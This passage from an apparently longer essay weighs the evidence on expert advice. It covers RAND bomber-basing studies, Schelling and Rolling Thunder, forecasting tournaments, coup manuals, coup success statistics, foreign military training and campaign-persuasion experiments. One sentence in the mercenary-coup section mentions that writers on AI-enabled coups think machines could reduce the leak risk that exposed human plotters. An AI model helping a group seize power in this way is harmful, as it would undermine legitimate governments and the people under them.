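General staffs and security councils consist of officials, who can obstruct a leader or even help to overthrow him. After 1945 the United States also paid civilians outside the government to think about war. Many of these "defence intellectuals" worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that began in 1946 under contract to the Air Force. They were close to pure advisers by Hobbes's test, since they commanded nobody and the Air Force lost only the benefit of their advice if it ignored them.

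RAND's analysts became known for systems analysis and game theory. Systems analysis compares complete ways of reaching a goal rather than individual weapons. The analyst states the objective, lists the alternatives and estimates what each would cost and achieve against an enemy who adapts. If none is good enough, the analyst designs a new one. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Strategists often used it without much mathematics, to ask what each side would do given what it expected the other to do.

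### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND about bases for its nuclear bombers, and Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, took on the problem. The bombers would spend peacetime mostly in the United States and move overseas once a war began. Most were B-47s, which could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, but the Soviet targets were at least 3,300 miles from American bases.

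In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared several ways of using bases. They worked out how costs and losses changed with a base's distance from the targets, the best places to enter Soviet airspace, American supplies and the Soviet bombers that might attack it. A base near the targets saved fuel but was also easy for Soviet bombers to reach.

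- Bombers could operate from overseas bases during the war. This was too dangerous, because warning times there were too short for the aircraft to escape, and a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of them.
- They could fly from the United States and refuel in the air. A campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets would then cost 3.2 times as much as one with refuelling on the ground.
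- They could fly from the United States and land briefly at overseas bases to refuel. Equipping such a base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, and the aircraft would rarely be there when an attack came.

Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred the last option. They also found that a surprise attack on the home bases using 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers, but adequate warning would cut the loss to under 20%. With about 1,600 aircraft, an 80% loss would leave 320 and a 20% loss would leave 1,280, so better warning could increase the surviving force as much as buying four times as many bombers.

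According to Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's work on air bases, the study helped convince Air Force leaders that the problem was urgent, but they chose refuelling in the air over the solution it recommended. RAND had looked for the cheapest adequate system, while Air Force leaders correctly expected the government to pay for a more expensive one. The Soviet hydrogen bomb had also made overseas refuelling bases more vulnerable, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted to stop depending on foreign bases.

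RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned that the bombers were still vulnerable and recommended some fifty measures, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. It also lists several other studies, some by the Air Force, that had reached the same conclusion, so somebody else would probably have raised the alarm without Wohlstetter, though perhaps later or less persuasively. Nobody can say whether the changes prevented a war, and Vick and Ashby were writing about RAND, their own employer. Still, this is a fairly good case of advice changing what a powerful client did, since the Air Force was plainly willing to reject the parts it disliked.

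### Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had negotiated over American aid to Europe, thought of war as a violent kind of bargaining. He distinguished deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to do something, from "compellence", which means persuading him to do something. Sent (2006) explains in *Some Like it Cold* that a threat hurts the person making it only when it fails, because he then has to carry it out. The hard part is getting the opponent to believe the threat, and giving up one's own options in advance can help.

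Schelling's reasoning worked well for nuclear weapons. If each side's bombers are vulnerable to attack, each side can win by striking first and fears that the other will. If both forces can survive an attack, neither side gains much by starting a war. He concluded that protecting weapons could make populations safer.

Compellence is harder than deterrence because the opponent has to give in visibly, and both sides need to know what would count as giving in. A deterred opponent only has to stay where he is, and can pretend he never meant to move.

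President Lyndon Johnson's government bombed North Vietnam to compel it to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, lasted 43 months. It began on 2 March 1965, when, according to Parks (1982), 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a small supply depot and a minor naval base. Johnson approved more targets gradually, so that each raid would also warn of worse to come. But Hanoi could equally take this restraint as a sign that the Americans lacked resolve, and its leaders cared more about unifying Vietnam than about saving their few factories.

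Sent describes Schelling's role in the strategy of bombing North Vietnam to send a signal as crucial. His friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, had asked him what kind of bombing would send the right one. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the source for much of this story, reports that the two men struggled to think of an activity that Hanoi would stop on demand, that Washington could quickly confirm had stopped, and that Hanoi couldn't simply resume afterwards. Schelling thought the bombing should end if it hadn't worked within a few weeks. If Kaplan's account is right, Johnson followed Schelling's theory but ignored his main reservation about it.

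Johnson might also have escalated gradually without any theorist's influence, because he remembered China's intervention in Korea and feared another. In *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter partly blames the campaign's failure on Johnson's political controls over the bombing. Many generals wanted to hit North Vietnam much harder from the start. That might have failed too, since the country was mostly agricultural and got its weapons from China and the Soviet Union.

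### Counting a war

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had been president of the Ford Motor Company and recruited several RAND analysts to the Pentagon. The Vietnam War had no front line to track, so officials needed other measures of progress. The army was trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, so the body count was especially important, and this gave officers a reason to exaggerate it. In Douglas Kinnard's survey of American generals who had served in Vietnam, published as *The War Managers* (1977), 61% said that units often inflated the count.

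From 1967, American advisers used the Hamlet Evaluation System to try to measure who controlled the countryside. Every month they graded some 12,000 hamlets from A to E, using eighteen indicators of security and development. Many advisers covered dozens of hamlets, spoke little Vietnamese and knew that poor grades might reflect badly on them. Hamlets could also get good grades for being quiet, even when they were quiet because the insurgents controlled them so firmly that they didn't need to fight.

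The hamlet data did have some value. In a later version of the system, a computer combined the answers to many questions into a score and rounded it to a grade. In a 2018 paper, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold. These hamlets were nearly alike, but the ones with the lower grade were more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased insurgent activity. The government had therefore collected some of the evidence needed to show that its bombing was backfiring, but nobody analysed it this way at the time.

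Some of the Pentagon's own analysis was good. In 1967 Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told McNamara that the enemy had started most of the larger firefights. It could therefore limit its losses by fighting less, however many troops the Americans sent. Johnson approved far fewer reinforcements than his commander in Vietnam wanted, but he didn't change the strategy.

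### The SIGMA war games

The war games that had forecast that the bombing would fail were part of a Pentagon series called SIGMA. The archive record for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964. Three teams of about fifteen people, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, played two rounds, and umpires decided the results by judgement instead of fixed rules.

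Robert H. Johnson, a former State Department official, later described a game from that year in which Hanoi responded to American pressure by sending more troops south. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), it ended with the American team still bombing while the situation in South Vietnam was "worse than ever". Johnson had led a wider study, which also predicted growing opposition at home.

The Hoover Institution lists national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, LeMay and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the participants in the SIGMA series, but sees little evidence that the games influenced policy.

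The president's advisers had some reason to discount a war game, because its result depends on what the players and umpires already believe. RAND had complained in 1956 that some high-level war games produced a reassuring American counterattack only because their designers had assumed there would be plenty of warning. Sent reports that Schelling couldn't get the players to start a war in the games he ran in 1961 about a crisis over Berlin. An official who took both the Berlin and Vietnam games literally would have concluded that escalation was easy to control in Berlin but impossible in Vietnam.

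The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, reported that the bombing also went ahead despite the judgement of the government's own intelligence agencies. Lyndon Johnson may have believed the agencies. He thought losing South Vietnam would ruin him at home, and he might have preferred a poor chance of success to certain defeat. More work could have improved Schelling's theory and the hamlet grades, but a better forecast wouldn't have helped a president who was willing to act against it.

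### Did the intellectuals matter?

The historian Kuklick (2007) argues in *Blind Oracles* that strategic thinkers had much less influence than they believed, and that their ideas mostly justified what politicians had already decided. He studied RAND, a group at Harvard and academics who became presidential advisers. A review for the Independent Institute notes that President Dwight Eisenhower had little use for RAND's ideas.

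If Kuklick is right that officials used theories to describe policies they would have chosen anyway, it is hard to hold Schelling responsible for Rolling Thunder. On that account, his theory could have made the bombing campaign sound more scientific, but it did not cause it.

The "missile gap" is a mixed case. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Vick and Ashby report that the officials in his administration with ties to RAND were particularly sceptical of this, and McNamara publicly rejected it within weeks of taking office, although the Air Force kept defending it. In 1961 the United States had 63 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These officials clearly weren't just repeating what their president had said, but the United States kept building missiles, and by 1963 it led by 631 to 100.

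Defenders of the strategists point to deterrence and arms control. The superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that they could survive an attack. Schelling and others urged a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, leaving each side vulnerable to the other's missiles. This would have been strange unless both accepted that being able to retaliate made war less likely. Both governments had other motives, such as saving money, and the US Navy wanted missile submarines for its own reasons. But the strategists' case for limiting defences is hard to dismiss as a justification for something politicians already wanted, because the idea was so counterintuitive before the strategists argued for it.

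### How well experts forecast

Strategic advice usually depends on a forecast of what others will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such forecasts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 82,000 estimates of the chances of possible events from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Typically they had to divide 100% among three outcomes: no change, more of something or less of it.

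On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds. Famous experts also tended to do worse than obscure ones, so a ruler who picked the most famous adviser might have got a worse forecaster.

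Later research was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a government would fall by a given date. The organisers scored each forecast by the square of its error, so lower scores were better. An 80% forecast scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happened and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it didn't.

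A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers clearly won. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in groups helped too. The top 2% of forecasters, whom Tetlock called "superforecasters", mostly stayed near the top in later years, which would be very unlikely if they had been lucky. Scoring hundreds of probability forecasts shows skill much sooner than counting a consultant's few wins and losses.

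The tournament doesn't overturn the earlier results, because most of its questions had clear answers within about a year, and Tetlock's experts did worse the further ahead they looked. Forecasting is also only part of advising. Someone has to think of a plan before anyone can estimate whether it will work, and a good plan may succeed under several forecasts.

### When analysis helped

Wohlstetter's problem was bounded because the Air Force could choose among a few kinds of base, and he could calculate most of what mattered from distances, costs and the effects of bombs. The enemy's intentions were uncertain, but he could test each option against many possible attacks. In Vietnam, the main unknown was how much suffering Hanoi would accept, and nobody had a reliable way to measure it. The tournament forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they got frequent, unambiguous results,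 whereas an adviser planning a war or a seizure of power may never get a second attempt.

The client also has to be able to act on the advice. The Air Force owned the bombers, had a large budget and could move its aircraft without Soviet cooperation. Johnson could order more bombing or less, but he couldn't make Hanoi give up, and he considered withdrawal unacceptable.

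## Coup manuals and professional coup planners

A coup is a sudden, illegal attempt to remove a government, usually by people who already work for the state and most often by soldiers. A small group sometimes takes over a country in a day through a coup, so coups seem a good place to look for cases where a clever plan won power for people who would otherwise have failed. Plotters have also had expert help from sources such as handbooks, foreign military courses, intelligence services and mercenaries.

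### Two books about coups

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte published *Technique du coup d'état* in 1931. He argued that taking over a modern state is a technical problem, which a small trained group can solve whatever the country's political conditions. His main example was the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, and he gave more credit to Leon Trotsky, who organised the uprising in Petrograd, than to Lenin. Trotsky rejected the argument in a 1932 lecture in Copenhagen, although it flattered him. As a Marxist, he had reason to credit social conditions over technique, but he also had a good case, since most of the Petrograd garrison had already stopped obeying the government.

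Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the best-known coup manual, is a revised edition of his 1968 handbook. Luttwak defines a coup as the use of a small but critical part of the state to displace the government from control of the rest. Plotters therefore need little force of their own, but they do need people inside the state. Success also depends heavily on circumstances they don't control, because Luttwak thinks coups are possible only in certain countries, such as those where few people take part in politics. Political Wire's *Coup d’État* (2020) quotes the commentator David Frum, who thought the book's important point was that coups are almost impossible in highly advanced societies. In the revised edition, Luttwak considers whether long economic distress could make stable democracies vulnerable.

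In August 1972, Moroccan air force jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner. The plane landed safely, and General Mohamed Oufkir, the defence minister behind the plot, was dead within a day. Luttwak reports in a preface that an annotated copy of his handbook turned up in Oufkir's study, but Luttwak is not a neutral witness, because the story promotes his book. The plot's failure doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since Oufkir may have ignored it or been unlucky. He already had high office and allies in the air force, so he might well have attempted the coup without the book.

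Researchers have tested little of the advice in coup manuals. The manuals treat capturing the incumbent leader as a key objective, but Matthews (2025) noted in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* that nobody had yet tested empirically whether doing so makes a coup more likely to succeed.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the others will do, because being on the losing side is dangerous and a divided army could start a civil war. He rejects both Luttwak's picture of a coup as a kind of battle that the more competent side tends to win and the idea that it is a kind of election among officers.

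Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining a winning coup is worth 10 to an officer, joining a losing one is worth −30, and staying out is worth 0. Joining and staying out are equally good for him when the chance of success is 75%, because 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. Suppose also that the coup needs half the officers. If they all expect each other to join, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if they all expect each other to stay out, they stay out and it fails. The same army with the same grievances can produce either result, so a plotter may only need to change what the officers expect.

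The Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this theory well. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) says that Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

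Economists have a version of the coordination game that leaves less room for such persuasion. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, start by noting that some regimes are so weak that any coup would succeed and some so strong that none could. Participation decides the outcome only in between, so that is presumably where a planner's skill could matter. They then assume that each potential participant has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the regime's strength. This small change leaves only one possible outcome. If b is the gain from a successful coup divided by the cost of joining a failed one, the coup succeeds when the share of people it needs is no more than

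b ÷ (1 + b)

In the example above, b is 10 ÷ 30, or one third, so a coup that needs up to a quarter of the officers will succeed, and one that needs half will fail. The officers' expectations now depend on the regime's strength and the stakes, and an announcement can't change them. Real officers may not reason this way, though. Baker and colleagues mention laboratory experiments that give only limited support to the theory's predictions.

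Singh's statistical evidence is thinner than his interviews. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that the statistics rest on two correlations: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Singh thinks generals are more credible than lower-ranking officers when they claim to have the army behind them. Sutton replies that generals may simply command more troops. Either way, the advantage comes from rank, which an adviser can't supply.

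Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it relies too heavily on Ghana, the setting for seven of Singh's eight case studies. One of Orbach's counterexamples is the July 1944 plot against Hitler. Its leaders included officers of the German general staff, who had adapted an existing emergency plan and were about as well trained in planning as anyone in the world. But both sides believed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived. When he survived the bomb, the plotters could no longer credibly claim the army's support, and the coup collapsed within hours.

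A reviewer for Good Authority wrote that every future failed coup would make her wonder why the plotters hadn't read Singh's book. Orbach thinks the Turkish plotters of 2016 did just what Singh would have recommended when they took over a major television station and announced that they had won. President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz suggests in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that a regime's legitimacy may come first, because plotters struggle to make a convincing case against a popular government. If she is right, much of what looks like skilful messaging results from having a weak opponent.

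### Why about half of all coups succeed

Baker and colleagues counted 839 cases between 1950 and 2021 in which a country had at least one coup attempt in a given year. Plotters succeeded in 376 of them, or 45%. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half succeeded. Attempts have since become rarer, but the success rate has stayed fairly stable. We can't tell from these rates alone whether planning or decades of handbooks have helped plotters.

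Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate can't tell us this. Plotters choose when to act, and in his model they move at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk. A simple version of the reasoning goes as follows. If success is worth G and failure costs L, an attempt is worth making once the chance of success, p, satisfies

p × G = (1 − p) × L, which gives p = L ÷ (G + L)

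If plotters have as much to lose as to gain, they act when their chance of success reaches 50%, and about half of them succeed. The success rate reflects their attitude to risk and is weak evidence of how strong their targets were or how good their plans were.

This makes expertise hard to measure from success rates. Suppose a group has a 35% chance of success and is waiting for 50%. A gifted adviser raises its chance to 50%, so it attempts a coup it might otherwise have delayed for years or abandoned. His advice has caused the attempt, and half the time a change of government, but the success rate among attempts is still 50%. Good advice would mainly increase the number of attempts.

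The model assumes that plotters judge their chances well and are free to wait, but an officer who expects to be arrested tomorrow may act on poor odds. The model would also fit almost any stable success rate, given a different ratio of losses to gains, so a rate near one half isn't strong evidence for it. The better evidence is that the rate barely changed while the number of attempts fell so much.

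The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The 839 cases include 198 coded as conspiratorial, all of which failed. These are probably plots that governments uncovered before anyone acted on them, in which case they failed by definition. Excluding them raises the success rate by 14 points, to 59% (376 of 641). That difference could easily be larger than the effect of a good planner.

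### Foreign training and coups

If expertise leads to more attempts, countries with better-trained officers should have more coups. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) tested this with data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. It looked mainly at International Military Education and Training (IMET), an American programme that teaches foreign officers military skills and respect for civilian control.

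Countries that received no IMET training in a given year had a 2.7% chance of a military-backed coup attempt the next year, compared with 5.3% for countries that received some. After Savage and Caverley controlled for wealth, past coups, regime type and other differences, the training was still associated with roughly double the risk. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage estimates that the annual risk for an average country rises from 1% to 2%.

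According to War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), countries with IMET training had 60% of coup attempts and almost two-thirds of successful coups. If half of all attempts succeeded, the success rate was roughly 55% with training and 43% without. Attempts therefore rose much more than the success rate, as Capozza's model would predict if training made plotters more capable.

Savage and Caverley think training abroad gives officers prestige, contacts and a professional identity separate from their government, as well as skills. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in 2012, wore the insignia of the US Marine Corps and was popular among the soldiers partly because he had taught them English, though neither of these is strategic counsel.

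The case of Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian officer, is a better test of planning skill, because he had already lost his position when he planned his coup. He took a master's degree at the US National Defense University and went home to command the president's security force, but later lost his post in a purge and fled to the United States. There he helped organise a small group of exiles and wrote a six-page strategy for overthrowing the president, using many Pentagon terms such as "centers of gravity". The coup attempt failed in December 2014, and Sanneh died in it.

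Other researchers doubt that training causes coups at all. PRI (2022), an American public radio organisation, reports that McLaughlin and colleagues found the same link for IMET but not for any other American programme they tracked. One of the others also teaches senior officers, who are best placed to attempt a coup. If military knowledge were the cause, it would be odd for only IMET to show the link. *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?* (2020) gives "we don't know" as its short answer. Earlier studies mostly ignored what the soldiers learned, so Scharpf and Savage's *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (2025) separates training by type of course.

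### Spies and mercenaries

The CIA had professional planners, money and the backing of a superpower. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. One was the 1953 coup in Iran, which the CIA officer Kermit Roosevelt later described in a memoir. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* quotes her finding that such interventions failed "more than 60 percent of the time" and that most didn't stay secret.

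That looks worse than the record of coups in general, but the two figures aren't comparable because O'Rourke's cases include attempts to arm rebels and influence elections. The United States also risked much less than the local people it supported, who might be executed if they failed. By the formula above, a sponsor with little to lose should accept worse odds, so even excellent American planners could have failed more often than officers who plotted for themselves. Poor organisation may also have contributed. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that the way government agencies shared the planning helps to explain the failures.

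In 2004, private professionals attempted a coup in Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-producing state in central Africa. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer with years of experience in private military companies, planned to replace President Teodoro Obiang with the exiled politician Severo Moto. That March, police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and nearly seventy other men after their plane stopped in Harare to collect weapons. Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party around the same time. South African intelligence had learned of the plot and warned both governments. Mann spent more than five years in prison before Obiang pardoned him.

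The men were experts in fighting, but they never got to use that expertise. They could hire soldiers and buy weapons, but each person they recruited or approached for money was another who might talk. Writers on AI-enabled coups think machines could reduce this risk. The men were also outsiders, so their plan was hardly a coup by Luttwak's definition, which involves using part of the state against the rest.

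Hired soldiers sometimes succeed. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard took over the Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, with about fifty men. He was acting for a former president against a deeply unpopular government that had dismissed most of its civil servants.

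## What experiments show about campaign strategy and consultants

Researchers have run many randomised trials on election campaigns. In these trials, the campaign randomly chooses which voters to contact or which advertisement each voter sees. The groups are alike on average in every other way, so a difference in how they vote comes from the contact or the advertisement, not from a stronger candidate or a better year. This removes the selection effects that make other advisers' records hard to interpret. Coups cannot be tested this way, and nobody has run comparable trials on the advice of chief ministers or general staffs.

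### What consultants claim

Consultants learn mostly from the few campaigns they have worked on. Grossmann (2009), in *Do the Strategists Know Something We Don't Know*, reviewed consultants' explanations of victory in trade magazines and books. One strategist thought a congressional candidate had won because she focused on national issues, while another long-shot candidate supposedly won partly by ignoring them. Consultants also give conflicting rules of thumb. They tell candidates to answer every attack but also to keep control of the campaign's subject, and answering an attack means talking about the opponent's subject.

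Consultants reply that their skill is knowing which rule suits the race. That may be true, but one victory is poor evidence for it, because a campaign involves hundreds of decisions and its strategist chooses afterwards which few to credit. Grossmann says that consultants ask whether a decision seemed to help an unlikely candidate, while political scientists ask whether it affected the result independently of everything else.

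Grossmann also thought that political scientists had dismissed consultants too quickly. Scholars had mostly tested whether campaigning has any effect, which doesn't show whether one strategy works better than another. Candidates who hired consultants did better even after controls for how competitive the race was, but once every serious candidate has consultants, researchers can't compare them with serious candidates who have none. In 2009 it was fair to say that the effects of most strategic decisions were unknown, but not that they were zero.

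### Contacting voters before a general election

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, and a random selection of them receives letters, phone calls or visits. Researchers then use surveys or precinct vote counts to see whether the contact changed voters' choices.

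Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, which they call "substantively zero". The most optimistic estimate they think the evidence allows is one in 175. Still, a campaign that reached a million voters would gain about 1,250 votes at the first rate and 5,700 at the second, and some elections are decided by smaller margins.

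The existing studies of personal contact were imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman ran their nine experiments with a national canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. Canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. The average effect on votes in general elections was again zero. Poor canvassing probably does not explain this result, because the same organisation had larger effects than usual in a primary and a special election in 2015.

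Campaigns can move voters earlier in the year, but the effect doesn't last. In one experiment, television advertising raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points when researchers measured it immediately, but they found no effect when they measured it again later. In another, the effect of early mail fell from 3.0 points to slightly below zero. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have heard the arguments they care about and mostly follow their party.

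Their explanation implies that persuasion should work better when the ballot gives no party cue. Campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly, had an average effect of 3.2 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but that estimate is imprecise and its confidence interval includes zero.

These experiments come close to measuring what one side's efforts add, because a rival campaign doesn't know which voters were randomly left off the contact list and so can't reply only to the ones who were contacted. In general elections, those efforts seem to add very little, which also counts against the old defence of campaigning that both sides' efforts work but cancel out.

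One exception involved real strategy. In several states the canvassing organisation ran large experiments early in the election cycle to find out which groups of voters it could persuade, and then concentrated on those groups. This seems to have worked only in some elections, and few campaigns have the money or expertise to do it.

### Do some advertisements work much better than others?

A small average effect could hide a few very effective advertisements among many ineffective ones. If so, a strategist who could tell them apart would be very valuable. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments over 29 weeks, with 34,000 Americans. Participants saw either campaign advertisements or one for car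 insurance, and then answered questions about the candidates.

In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It made little difference whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight mistakes in the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.

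Coppock and colleagues also show how campaign folklore could arise. Four of their weekly results for candidates' ratings stood out, one positive and three negative, but with 59 comparisons, about three should look significant by chance alone. If journals had published only those four, theorists would probably have explained each by the advertisement's content or the mood of that week. A consultant who remembers one startling success and one disaster is in much the same position as a reader of those journals.

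Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) had enough data to detect smaller differences. Campaigns usually keep the results of their advertising experiments private, but Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, gave the researchers every relevant experiment it had run for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. This meant that nobody could leave out the failures. The data covered 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns.

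In each experiment, people recruited online watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement about a topic such as texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers estimated the average effect and the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how much the advertisements differed in effect, apart from chance variation.

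| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. The 2018 average is less certain than the others because people who had not seen a campaign advertisement were more likely to skip the question or give no opinion. That problem should affect comparisons between advertisements much less.

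The differences in persuasiveness between advertisements are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effects. Across the three settings, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so it is common for an advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than average.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried to predict which advertisements would do best. Research assistants coded each one for features that academics or consultants think important, such as its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it gave facts. Only one of 39 checks was consistent across elections. Advertisements the assistants considered "pushy" did more for a candidate's popularity in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't reliably win more votes, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in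 2020. If what works changes that quickly, long campaign experience may be worth much less than consultants suppose.

### What a better advertisement is worth

Hewitt and colleagues calculate that the effects in these surveys are about 100 times as large as those in the field. The respondents watched a whole advertisement and answered questions straight away, whereas real viewers may ignore it and have weeks to forget it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore base their simulations on an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 for each vote it wins.

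Suppose a Senate campaign has $5 million for television. At $200 a vote, an average advertisement would win it 25,000 votes. One that is a standard deviation better, or 51% more effective, would win 37,750, and one that is a standard deviation worse would win 12,250.

The campaign doesn't know which advertisement is which, so suppose it makes five and tests them. The best of five is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above average, which would make it 59% more effective. But tests are noisy, and the campaign will sometimes pick the wrong one. If the chance errors are as large as the real differences between advertisements, the expected advantage falls to

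1.16 × 51% ÷ √2 ≈ 42%

If making and testing the advertisements costs $500,000, the campaign has $4.5 million left. Spent on the chosen advertisement, that would win about 32,000 votes, compared with 25,000 if the campaign had skipped testing and spent the full $5 million on an average one. The gain of roughly 7,000 votes is 0.35% of the total in a state where two million people vote, enough to decide only a very close race.

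This calculation assumes that an advertisement's advantage shrinks in the field by the same proportion as its overall effect. Hewitt and colleagues make the same assumption. They don't know of any direct test, although some indirect evidence supports it. If the better advertisement had no advantage on television, the campaign in the example would have wasted its $500,000 and lost 2,500 votes.

In the study's simulations, which cover media budgets from $500,000 to $5 million, campaigns do best when they spend about 10% to 13% of the budget on testing. Wealthier campaigns win votes for around $50 less each than small ones, because they can afford more tests and then show the best advertisement to more people. This fits the idea that good counsel multiplies power the client already has. Four of the study's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, but the other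 four analysed the data independently.

Many campaigns already seem to see value in testing advertisements. Swayable tested advertisements for Democrats in 20 of the 36 most competitive House races of 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018.

### Can professionals pick the better message?

A campaign wouldn't need to pay for tests if its consultants could tell which message would work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, checked whether consultants can. They collected 172 written messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, and measured how much each one changed opinions in a survey experiment with more than 23,000 people.

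Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Practitioners with long experience did no better than the rest, and neither did those who considered themselves experts on the issue. Most of the practitioners should have been good at the task, since 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

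The result is a serious problem for anyone who sells intuition about messages, but it has limits. Professionals had already used all 172 messages in real politics, so they had presumably thrown out the worst ideas. Someone who can't rank several plausible messages may still be good at avoiding a disastrous one. The study also tested written arguments about issues, and writing them is a small part of a strategist's job.

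Poor feedback may explain why experience helped so little. A consultant whose candidate wins by four points never finds out whether the slogan added a point or took one away. Kalla recommends that practitioners run survey experiments instead of trusting their instincts. For this job, the most useful thing a consultant can offer may therefore be a reliable test, which another competent firm could also supply.

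### How strategies spread

Even if consultants can't tell what works, they may decide what many candidates do. Nyhan and Montgomery found that candidates who share consultants campaign in similar ways. In an example they give from 2010, the consultant Tommy Hopper admitted reusing a message from a Kansas congressional race for clients in Tennessee and Alabama, one of whom was running for agriculture commissioner.

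Nyhan and Montgomery looked for this more systematically, using existing scores of candidates' websites from the 2002, 2004 and 2006 House elections. One score measured how much candidates emphasised issues on which the public trusted their party. Another measured whether they took risks, such as attacking the opponent, or played safe by talking about their experience and local roots. Nyhan and Montgomery counted two candidates as connected if both had paid the same firm at least $25,000.

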